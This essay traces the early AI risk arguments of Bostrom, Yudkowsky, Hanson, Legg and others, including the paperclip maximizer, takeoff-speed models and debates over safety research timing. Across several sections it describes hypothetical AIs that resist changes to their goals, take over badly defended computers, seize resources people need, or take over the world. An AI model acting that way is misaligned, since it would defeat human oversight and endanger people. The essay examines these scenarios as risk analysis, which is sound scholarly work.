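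This reply works better for the earliest date than for the latest. Hardly anyone thinks a 1970s computer could have run a human-level mind, so weak hardware is a good reason not to expect one yet. A latest date also depends on how soon people find the right software once they have the hardware, and Bostrom had only his wild guess about that. His calculation was enough to show that superintelligence by 2033 deserved serious thought, but not whether to expect it in 2015 or 2060, so later writers also turned to surveys of AI researchers.

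### A priority without a date

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. People normally learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but that doesn't work for existential risks because humanity may not recover from the first error. He proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

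Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. He meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He had presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments, and wrote that the paper had also benefited from discussions with Bill Joy. So his first audience already worried about the same things as Yudkowsky.

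*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because a catastrophe that caused mass suffering around the world would not meet it if humanity could recover. Bostrom wrote that even the worst past disasters, including world wars, were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He added that endurable risks could still be very serious, but anyone who ranks causes by Maxipok will rank them far down the list.

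Bostrom fully explained his reason for ranking causes this way a year later, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it had 10¹³ stars, which could support 10²³ people at any one time if each star supported ten billion. If a future civilisation instead ran human minds on computers powered by those stars, there could be 10³⁸ lives every century. For the second figure, he reused his 1998 estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a brain.

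At first sight, these numbers favour haste. Even on the smaller figure, every second of delay in settling the supercluster costs more than ten trillion potential lives. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. To see why, take the smaller figure and suppose that people live for a hundred years each and that their civilisation lasts a billion years. The future then contains 10³⁰ lives. Now compare two achievements by their expected value, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it:

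- Starting ten years sooner adds a tenth of a century, or 10²² lives.
- Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 1 per cent of 10³⁰, or 10²⁸ lives.

The cut in risk is worth a million times as much. It would justify delaying everything by ten million years, which is close to the figure Bostrom gives.

The size of the population cancels out of this comparison, so ten billion people give the same ratio as 10²³. The ratio depends only on the length of the future compared with the length of the delay. Bostrom went slightly too far when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of colonisation outweighs any effect on its date, because with these numbers, colonising ten years sooner is worth as much as cutting the risk by one in a hundred million.

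The calculation also assumes that a civilisation that survives the present danger is safe from then on. If every later century carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, the future would last only about 100,000 years on average, and reducing the present risk by one percentage point would be worth about a thousand years of delay. That reduction would still be worth more than avoiding a ten-year delay, but a hundred times more instead of a million.

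Bostrom was addressing total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. He also considered someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For her, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of six billion people, a loss he thought comparable to world poverty and disease. She also has a reason to hurry if advanced technology might give people now alive enormously long lives, because many of them will die before it arrives. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly when he counted 150,000 deaths a day. Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed therefore depends on a disputed ethical view, but extinction is very bad on both views.

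Readers took up the ranking quickly. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, took Bostrom's paper to mean that philanthropists should devote themselves primarily to preventing extinction. The EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes that later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand into space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

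### Paperclips

That argument could also justify giving money to asteroid tracking. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) made the case about AI in particular. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years", because reaching human level looked much harder than improving from there. In 1998 he had described a slower, minimum rate of improvement, in which faster chips alone would double an AI's speed every 18 months. At that rate, the AI would be only eight times faster after four and a half years. A takeoff of days requires the AI to improve its own design very quickly, and he did not estimate how quickly it could.

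The paper's lasting contribution was Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. He used it first to show that a machine can be extremely intelligent without sharing any human motive. Later in the paper, he used it to show how well-meaning programmers' mistake in the goal system could lead the machine to turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

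Unlike the robots people expect from films, the machine in the story doesn't hate anyone or rebel against its instructions. The Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal has little apparent danger or emotional weight. If the goal were to win a war, readers might conclude that the danger lay in giving machines warlike goals. The paperclips are also easier to picture than Bostrom's earlier version from 2002, in which a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

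They are also easier to laugh at, and an article on AI ethics that Innovation Toronto reposted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* calls the scenario "apparently silly" before explaining its serious point. People disagree about what that point is. According to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, many readers took the lesson to be that people might give an AI the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said that the original idea was that people try to give the AI one goal, but its internal processes produce another that looks arbitrary to them. The mistake in the goal system that Bostrom described could be of either kind. In both cases, the example shows that such a disaster is possible but gives no reason to think it likely, and Bostrom did not claim that it did.

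Bostrom wanted people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Like Yudkowsky, he hoped it would arrive before nanotechnology, because if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the dangers of both.

This reasoning works only if the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence 30 per cent. The total risk is 30 per cent if superintelligence is built first and 37 per cent if it is built second. But if the extra years of preparation cut the risk from superintelligence to 20 per cent, waiting brings the total down to 28 per cent. The advice to hurry is compatible with putting safety before speed, but it depends on the assumption that extra time for safety research would not help much.

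### Tiny probabilities

The astronomical numbers create a problem for anyone who simply maximises expected value. Suppose a stranger promises that a gift of $100 will cut the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, the expected gain is ten billion lives, more than the population of the world, so that person must give the money to the stranger rather than to a hospital. If the stranger's story is less believable, he can make up for it by describing a larger future. Yudkowsky later named this problem Pascal's mugging. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 10²⁰ from none, and the gift might just as easily raise the risk as lower it.

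The advocates answered that they did not think the probability was tiny. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the chance were about 1 per cent. In his 2003 paper on AI ethics, he saw no good reason to think the probability was negligible that superintelligence would be created within the lifetime of some people then alive.

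This only partly answers the charge that the advocates relied on absurdly small probabilities. The 25 per cent is Bostrom's subjective opinion about all existential risks together, and AI accounts for only part of it. Even a donor who agreed with that figure could have almost no chance of changing the risk. Bostrom also invited the charge by writing that even the slightest effect was enough.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, that a whole field of safety research could remove a tenth of that risk, and that one donor pays for a thousandth of the field. The donor then lowers the risk by five in a million. Multiplied by the six billion people alive in 2003, that is an expected 30,000 lives saved, which would justify a large gift without counting future people. If the gift actually lowers the risk by something nearer one in 10²⁰, the case for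 giving relies entirely on future people, and it is reasonable to refuse.

The least certain of these numbers is how much the research would help. Bostrom argued that there was less scholarly work on existential risks than on the life of the dung fly, and that a million dollars could therefore vastly increase the amount of research. But more research lowers the risk only if it produces something that the people building a superintelligence can use and do use.

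## The argument that safety work cannot wait for a date, 2001–2010

Yudkowsky's doubts that a superhuman mind would be benevolent led to his first long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Singularity Institute published in June 2001. It used the name "Friendly AI" for AI that helps people and doesn't harm them, however far it improves beyond human ability. He still meant to build a superhuman AI as soon as he could. Over the next few years he decided that he had to learn how to make it safe first, and he developed an argument for starting that work immediately, whenever advanced AI might arrive.

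### Planning for the fastest case

Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to distinguish two kinds of caution. A cautious investor assumes that half as many people as expected will pay to cross it, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many as expected will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He thought that people who made forecasts about AI were cautious like the investor, and that people who designed it should be cautious like the engineer.

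| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help | Rapidly, under its own direction |
| How long is takeoff? | Months or years to pass human ability | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| How much power does the AI have? | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology, so bargaining may not work |
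| What if something goes wrong? | Someone pulls the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |

A designer who does not know how long takeoff will last should plan for it to take only hours. An AI that stays friendly when it could overpower everyone will probably also stay friendly when it runs the traffic lights, but the reverse doesn't follow.

Yudkowsky supported this with arithmetic about stakes. The lives of a few million people depend on an AI that controls traffic, and billions depend on a superhuman one. One-thousandth of the six billion people then alive is six million, so a 0.1 per cent chance of a superhuman AI should count about as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI. Yudkowsky said he was not strictly that kind of utilitarian, and wanted only to show that planners should consider stakes as well as probabilities. He also thought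 the chance was much higher than 0.1 per cent. He wrote that an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely case, as well as the cautious one to plan for.

Someone who rejects that forecast can still accept the planning rule, but building in extra safety takes longer, and someone else may finish a less safe AI first. Yudkowsky admitted that a designer can make assumptions so pessimistic that the problem becomes impossible. He advised people not to give up too early, because the extra safety "may not cost as much as you expect", but he gave no estimate.

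Planning only for the fastest case can also leave useful work undone. If AI stayed near human level for ten years, people could watch it, correct it and pass laws about it, but a designer who assumes takeoff will last a weekend has no reason to prepare for that. By 2008 Yudkowsky accepted a version of this point, writing that a strategy must not leave people worse off if no sudden leap occurs. He expected the technical work to be useful either way.

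### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky dated his real change of mind to late 2002. In the blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he had not seen the danger before. He had grown up loving technology and thought of the future as indestructible. He knew that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but believed that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not feel that failure could really happen. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes kill people but still doesn't wear a seat belt.

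He then considered what his 1997 proposals would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, and concluded that the risk he had argued for taking would have killed him and everyone else. He had once argued that anyone who stops to work on safety will lose to someone who doesn't. He now suspected that people who made this argument could vividly imagine losing to a rival but could not imagine killing six billion people by mistake. He should have said "I'm not ready," but he found this hard because people who wanted to build general AI respected code, or at least a request for funding to write it.

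His earlier writing mostly supports this account, although he gave it six years later and it makes a tidy story of how he grew up. In 1999 he had listed leaving the seed AI alone among the risks a mature person accepts, and in 2001 he demanded a first version without fatal errors while still hurrying to build it. He changed his mind by rethinking his own designs, not because a program had misbehaved, so someone who didn't share his view of how such designs would behave had no new evidence to consider.

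Yudkowsky still planned to build an AI and still felt short of time. In December 2002 he wrote, in a passage a commenter later quoted under one of his posts, that he would be glad to see someone try to enhance human intelligence instead. He thought that would take at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering, and he added that "Moore's Law goes on ticking."

Yudkowsky had seen Moore's law as good news in the 1990s, but in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he explained why it had become bad news. Someone who doesn't understand intelligence, he argued, can try one design after another until something improves itself, and cheaper computing makes this easier every year. He thought computing power did nothing to help make an AI friendly, so the time available kept shrinking while the amount of work stayed the same. He made the claim about friendliness in a parenthesis and did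 not defend it. It is probably too strong, because faster computers also let safety researchers run more experiments.

The essay is better known for its proposal for what a friendly AI should do. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. If the wishes turned out to be too chaotic to work out, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

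He warned readers not to spend much time on choosing the AI's goal. A good goal was necessary, but he thought the hardest part was specifying any goal in a way that didn't kill everyone. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Until someone solved that problem, the designer's intentions would make no difference to the result. He compared arguing about the goal to planning the party after a revolution not yet won. The institute would have to solve all of these problems and build the AI before anyone else threw together a machine that could improve itself.

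### Years needed and years available

His fullest case for starting early is a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. The chapter is called *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), though Yudkowsky had written most of it well before then: the institute's Korean translation gives the date of the draft as 31 August 2006. He was answering people who told him that nobody needs to worry about Friendly AI while there is no AI, a reply that the AI researcher Andrew Ng later sharpened into a joke about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky called it "misguided or downright suicidal". His argument runs as follows:

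1. An AI might make a sudden, large leap in intelligence, for reasons that he and Hanson argued over later in 2008.
2. People living before past technological revolutions usually did not see them coming, so nobody can count on a long warning.
3. The mathematics of Friendly AI will take years to develop, and people need it before the first general AI exists.
4. Not knowing the date is therefore no reason to put off the work.

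According to this argument, the start of safety work should depend on how much risk of being unprepared for AI people are willing to accept. The time safely available is the longest period over which the chance that AI arrives stays within that risk. Work should start as soon as the required research would take at least that long.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI arrives within 20 years, and that people will accept a 10 per cent risk of being unprepared. Then *S*, the time available for the research, is 20 years. Research that takes 25 years should have started five years ago, while research that takes five years can wait another 15. But 10 per cent is a lot to accept when the danger is extinction. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, about half a per cent, someone who will accept only a 1 per cent risk has less than two years, so even the five-year programme should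 have started more than three years ago.

On the same assumption, the chance that AI exists reaches 50 per cent only after about 130 years. So a person can think that AI will probably not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive and still have good reason to start the research now. If the 25-year programme starts today, there is a 12 per cent chance that AI arrives before it ends. If it starts in 20 years, the chance is 21 per cent. The delay raises that chance by about nine percentage points, which is a large increase but matters only if the research would work.

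Waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to finish the research. Someone who expects a visible takeoff lasting thirty years therefore has a reasonable case for waiting, contrary to Yudkowsky, even if she agrees with him about the date.

The argument is weakest on *R*. Yudkowsky said only that the foundations would take years, and he doubted that money could shorten the work. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI, he thought, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to mention it, and most of what they produced would be worthless. He preferred long grants for a few young researchers who were already interested. This fits the rest of the argument, because if money can't speed up the work, the only way to finish on time is to start early. But he also described AI as a field in chaos, and the first years of research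 count towards *R* only if people know enough to make progress. He replied that people could need Friendly AI even if they were unable to make progress on it. That is true, but starting the research early would not help in that case.

### Legg's objection

Some of the best criticism of the plan came from Shane Legg, in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. Legg, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, took AI risk seriously. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted to find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky. He wrote that people who work on safety without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things, and that making an AI friendly will take longer than building the first powerful one. A group that insists on finishing the safety work before building a powerful AI is therefore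 unlikely to be first.

Yudkowsky replied that the two tasks were not separate. He described Friendly AI research as AI research with the unstable designs crossed out, and said that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He had already found some basic problems that looked fatal to him, and other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding them. He compared the task to a sheer blank wall, which doesn't get lower when the climber is short of time. He thought people had to stop thinking about their rivals before they could see what the problem required.

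This answers part of the objection. But if safety can't be separated from the design, nobody can solve it without a design, which is close to what Legg had said. Yudkowsky had no design he trusted, and elsewhere in the same discussion he wrote that his past failures had kept him from writing any code so far.

Legg answered that none of this changed his point about the race. He said Yudkowsky's small group was one of many around the world, and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. (In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky had called neural networks too opaque for Friendly AI, and evolved programs unsuited to it.) Legg wanted to maximise the safety of whichever powerful AI came first. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought the idea of safety was nuts, so he thought even modest precautions would be an improvement. He would rather someone switched on a machine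 that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would.

Another commenter asked how much safety research a careful group should do before it goes ahead at full speed. The answer depends on whether partial safety is worth anything. The table below uses invented numbers and gives a rival's machine a 1 per cent chance of being safe.

| Years of safety research | Chance of still being first | Own machine is safe, if partial work helps | Overall chance of a safe first AI | Own machine is safe, if only complete work helps | Overall chance of a safe first AI |
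| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 30.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 10% | 90% | 9.9% | 90% | 9.9% |

The group should stop after ten years if partial work helps, as Legg assumed, but carry on for twenty if safety is pass or fail, as Yudkowsky believed, even though it will then lose the race nine times out of ten. Neither man had evidence about which assumption was true. But a group that expects to lose should also consider how to make the winner's AI safer. Raising the rival's chance of being safe from 1 to 15 per cent would add more than twelve percentage points to the bottom row, more than the group can achieve by finishing its own machine. This favours Legg's advice to work on whichever AI comes first, provided its builders will listen.

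Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own general AI project, was friendlier in the same comments. He expected the breakthrough to come from practical work, and thought that people who had studied the theory would then be well placed to guide the next steps. For them to do so, there would have to be some time between the breakthrough and the point of no return, which Yudkowsky did not expect.

### The short case for outsiders

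In 2010 the institute summarized its case in a few pages written for outsiders. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is much milder than anything Yudkowsky had written alone. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI and that they couldn't be very confident it would arrive within the next few decades, but they couldn't rule it out either. They argued that although the founders of the field had badly underestimated the problem in 1956, this did not prove it was insoluble, and researchers now had better algorithms, far more data, faster machines and more money. Given the stakes, it seemed best to allow for human-level AI in the medium term.

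They left out nanotechnology and described an AI that endangers people by using robots and data networks to take the energy and other resources they need to live. They also left out takeoff in hours or weeks, saying only that an AI might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. They acknowledged that improvements might get harder as the easy ones ran out. They described the idea behind coherent extrapolated volition without using the name. They did not mention any plan for the institute to build the first AI itself. They wrote that the institute was too small even to do all the research, and that they hoped to get others started.

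The 2010 paper follows the layered approach that Yudkowsky had planned a decade earlier, and his 2008 chapter comes first on its reading list. Whatever the reason, leaving out nanotechnology and a takeoff over a weekend makes the paper's case stronger, because a reader can accept it without believing in either.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also wrote in the paper that learning how to reduce the risks will become easier as advanced AI gets closer, which is a reason to wait. They proposed concentrating for now on work whose benefits compound, such as starting research programmes that others can build on. This claim is narrower than the one in the 2008 chapter. It justifies training a few researchers early, but not trying to finish the theory before anyone knows what the first advanced AI will look like.

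Goertzel was not persuaded, although in 2001 he had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the institute's fear. Anyone who wanted one, he said, had to construct it. He granted that advanced AI might be an existential risk, but thought the institute was claiming much more. The 2010 paper would not have satisfied him. It sets out how a disaster could happen, but gives no probability for any of the steps and mostly describes what "might" or "could" occur. That is enough to justify some research, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely.

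## The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over takeoff speed

Two years before Goertzel complained that he couldn't find the institute's argument, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to set one out. They debated it on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts, a live debate from 2011 and a technical report by Yudkowsky. "Foom" was their word for a fast takeoff driven by self-improvement.

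Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written program would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

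Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether takeoff would be local, meaning confined to one project. Yudkowsky noted that Hanson objected to this claim, whereas most critics objected to the claim that takeoff would be fast. Hanson expected the world economy to start doubling every week to a month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. But he thought it unlikely that one project would get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world.

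### One program that outruns the world

Yudkowsky's scenario went roughly like this:

1. A small team finds enough insights to write a program that can make useful improvements to itself.
2. The program rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, which people cannot do to their own brains.
3. Each improvement makes others easier to find, until one leads on average to more than one more.
4. Rival programs with different designs can't use these improvements, so the first program keeps the gains.
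5. Within weeks or hours it can produce technology that would have taken people decades.

Yudkowsky explained the third step by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. At an average of 0.9994, it would have died out. The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.5 more, the total, including the first, is two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and progress stops. At an average of 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or above there is no limit, so a small change in the program could turn slow progress into runaway progress.

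Yudkowsky thought a program's self-improvement would either fizzle or explode, because a gentle rise would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He had two examples of fizzling. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster only once, by perhaps 50 per cent. Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. He had no example of an explosion in software. He also pointed out that Fermi could calculate when his reactor would start because uranium atoms are interchangeable. Nobody can do that for a program, because it cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and the average return may fall as the easy improvements run out.

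Yudkowsky also argued that a sudden gain in hardware could cause a jump in capability. A program that had been improving slowly might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while Yudkowsky imagined a program spreading to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. When Hanson doubted that a program could take over within a few weeks, Yudkowsky replied that a processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations, one after another, in a single week. A neuron firing a hundred times a second would need about 300,000 years to fire that many times. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because a single processor operation accomplishes very little. If a program needed a million operations to match one step of thought in a brain, it would do about four months of human thinking in a week. That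 is still fast, but a rival with ten good engineers could keep up for a while.

### Chimpanzees, genes and evolution

Yudkowsky saw the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few last changes turn a mediocre design into a powerful one. The two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, since a few million years is long enough for many separate improvements to build on one another.

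Hanson instead attributed the size of humans' lead over chimpanzees to the difficulty of passing useful genes between species, which left chimpanzees no way to copy whatever the first humans had stumbled on. The first farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because other people could copy them. The human advantage also took a very long time to produce much power, since foragers with human brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years without cities or machines. The comparison with chimpanzees is decent evidence that a small difference in design can matter enormously, but it does little to show that whoever has the better design will rule the world within weeks.

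The second piece of evidence is the size of the genome. A computer could store the three billion letters of human DNA in about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. A human brain also doesn't seem to need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's. If so little information can specify a human mind, the design may depend on a modest number of ideas, which a small team could conceivably find. But the genome specifies a newborn, who then spends about twenty years learning from other people before doing any science. A short design may therefore need a vast amount of learned content to be useful. It is also easier to steal than a long one, so the team that finds it may not keep its lead.

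Yudkowsky's third argument was that evolution produced the human brain without visibly slowing down, even though it is a very simple process that tries small variations on what already exists and has no foresight. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that better brain designs do not become sharply harder to find, at least up to the human level, and that engineers who understood intelligence would find them much faster than evolution did.

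This is his best evidence about diminishing returns, but evolution tested its designs on enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and no small team can do that. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species that reached human intelligence can study its own history, so we would find that our ancestors kept advancing even if life on almost every other planet had stopped short of that level. And because that history ends at the human level, it gives no direct evidence of how hard the next step is.

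### Many small improvements

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

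Engelbart had the right big ideas decades early, but they did not make his team unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting, because a computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain, whereas his AI would be changing the equivalent of its own. He was right that the two cases differ, but that doesn't establish how much a program would gain by rewriting itself.

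Hanson then made the same point about minds, which he thought were like cities. Nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and grow rich enough to conquer the world, because a city works well only when people get many details right. For Hanson, the important question was how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture (its basic design) and how much from its content (everything it knows).

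Hanson and Yudkowsky both drew lessons from the work of Lenat, who had written the program Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, which Hanson found reasonable, and had started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained words without any understanding behind them, and said he would not fear it even on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson, who thought content mattered most, needed to explain why Cyc had so much of it and showed so little intelligence, while Yudkowsky, who emphasized architecture, needed to explain why Eurisko had stalled.

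They also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky observed that programmers in 2008 could buy data for a new program but not knowledge that it could use directly. He argued that even two copies of the same program would form different concepts from their experience and need a special language to exchange them. Hanson pictured developers who follow common standards, sell to customers and improve their systems mainly by adding content. The whole industry might then grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind.

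By this stage the disagreement was specific enough to test. Yudkowsky said that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought it unlikely. He did not think they could continue smoothly to slightly beyond the cleverest people without the AI coming to understand its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out a world of many specialised AIs, each with human-level common sense in only one field. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a millionfold, and said this was still nowhere near enough. He did not explain why, but a program that starts out nearly powerless would presumably need far more than that to overtake the world.

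In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. Yudkowsky defended the proposition that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. He still thought the main question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking would be, which neither man had a way to measure.

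### Growth modes and brain emulations

Hanson preferred to forecast from economic history. He divided the human past into three modes of growth, each with a roughly steady doubling time.

| Mode | Approximate doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next mode, with a speed-up of 60 to 280 times | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 280 times |

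Hanson's own estimate of the next mode's doubling time, a week to a month, is a little shorter than this simple division gives. He thought the transition would take a few years at most and that the world would be substantially overdue for one within a century.

Three modes provide only two speed-ups, which differ by a factor of nearly five, so they are a thin basis for a forecast. Hanson was fairly open about this, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky objected that all the past figures come from human brains running at the same speed, and he saw no reason for the pattern to hold once something else did the thinking. He could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought a doubling time of a month was far too slow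 for an AI that rewrote itself. Hanson answered that he had not assumed any particular invention, and that his estimate covered all the possibilities together.

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. He took it to mean that the biggest accelerations come when something improves the process of improvement, as sex did for evolution and writing did for human thought. But at most two of the five dramatic events Hanson listed from the fossil record fitted the theory, and the arrival of humans did not speed up growth much more than farming or industry did. Yudkowsky replied that ordinary inventions can also have huge effects, and that he was only asking what would happen when self-improvement was added. This reply is fair, but it means that almost any historical record would fit his theory.

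Hanson expected the next mode to begin with brain emulations, also called uploads. He guessed from trends in the technology that they were two to six decades away, and he expected them before hand-written AI. He thought hardly anyone would fund a trillion-dollar project with a 1 per cent chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion dollars. The leading group would probably be no more than about a year ahead. It would be unable to resist selling emulated workers, even if rivals learned some of its secrets, because the sales would bring in so much money. The economy as a whole would then speed up.

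Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, argued that emulations could also produce a single winner. He said the first project to make emulated engineers that cost less than human ones could copy its most capable and loyal people by the million, set them to improving emulations, and sell nothing until it was far ahead. Hanson called this a basic confusion about economics, arguing that making money from one product doesn't make a firm better at inventing the next. James Miller, an economist who also wrote a guest post, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

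Shulman made the stronger argument, at least for a project willing to give up early sales. Its product would be researchers, and a rival with borrowed money could not hire a million of them. But his scenario also requires the project to keep its secret and acquire a large share of the world's computers, probably with a government's help, which would be hard to do without anyone noticing.

### How the returns shape the curve

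Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the central issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its curves for these returns and say which ones history rules out. He offered this as a research programme and left most of the questions open.

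A simple equation shows what is at stake:

dI/dt = cIᵏ

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is its rate of increase, *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* determines how strongly that rate depends on current intelligence. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

| *k* | Time to grow tenfold | A hundredfold | A thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 43 years | 180 years | 612 years |
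| 1 | 23 years | 46 years | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 13.7 years | 18 years | 19.4 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 9.9 years | 9.99 years |

When *k* is below 1, each gain helps with the next, but the percentage growth rate falls. When *k* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When *k* is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and unless some physical limit intervenes, *I* becomes infinite after a finite time (20 years if *k* is 1.5, ten years if *k* is 2), as in Yudkowsky's 1996 arithmetic.

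After five years the system is 56 per cent more intelligent if *k* is 0.5, 65 per cent if it is 1, and 100 per cent if it is 2. Measurements of intelligence are rough, so observers could easily fail to tell these cases apart during those five years. If *k* were 2, the system's intelligence would grow without limit within another five years.

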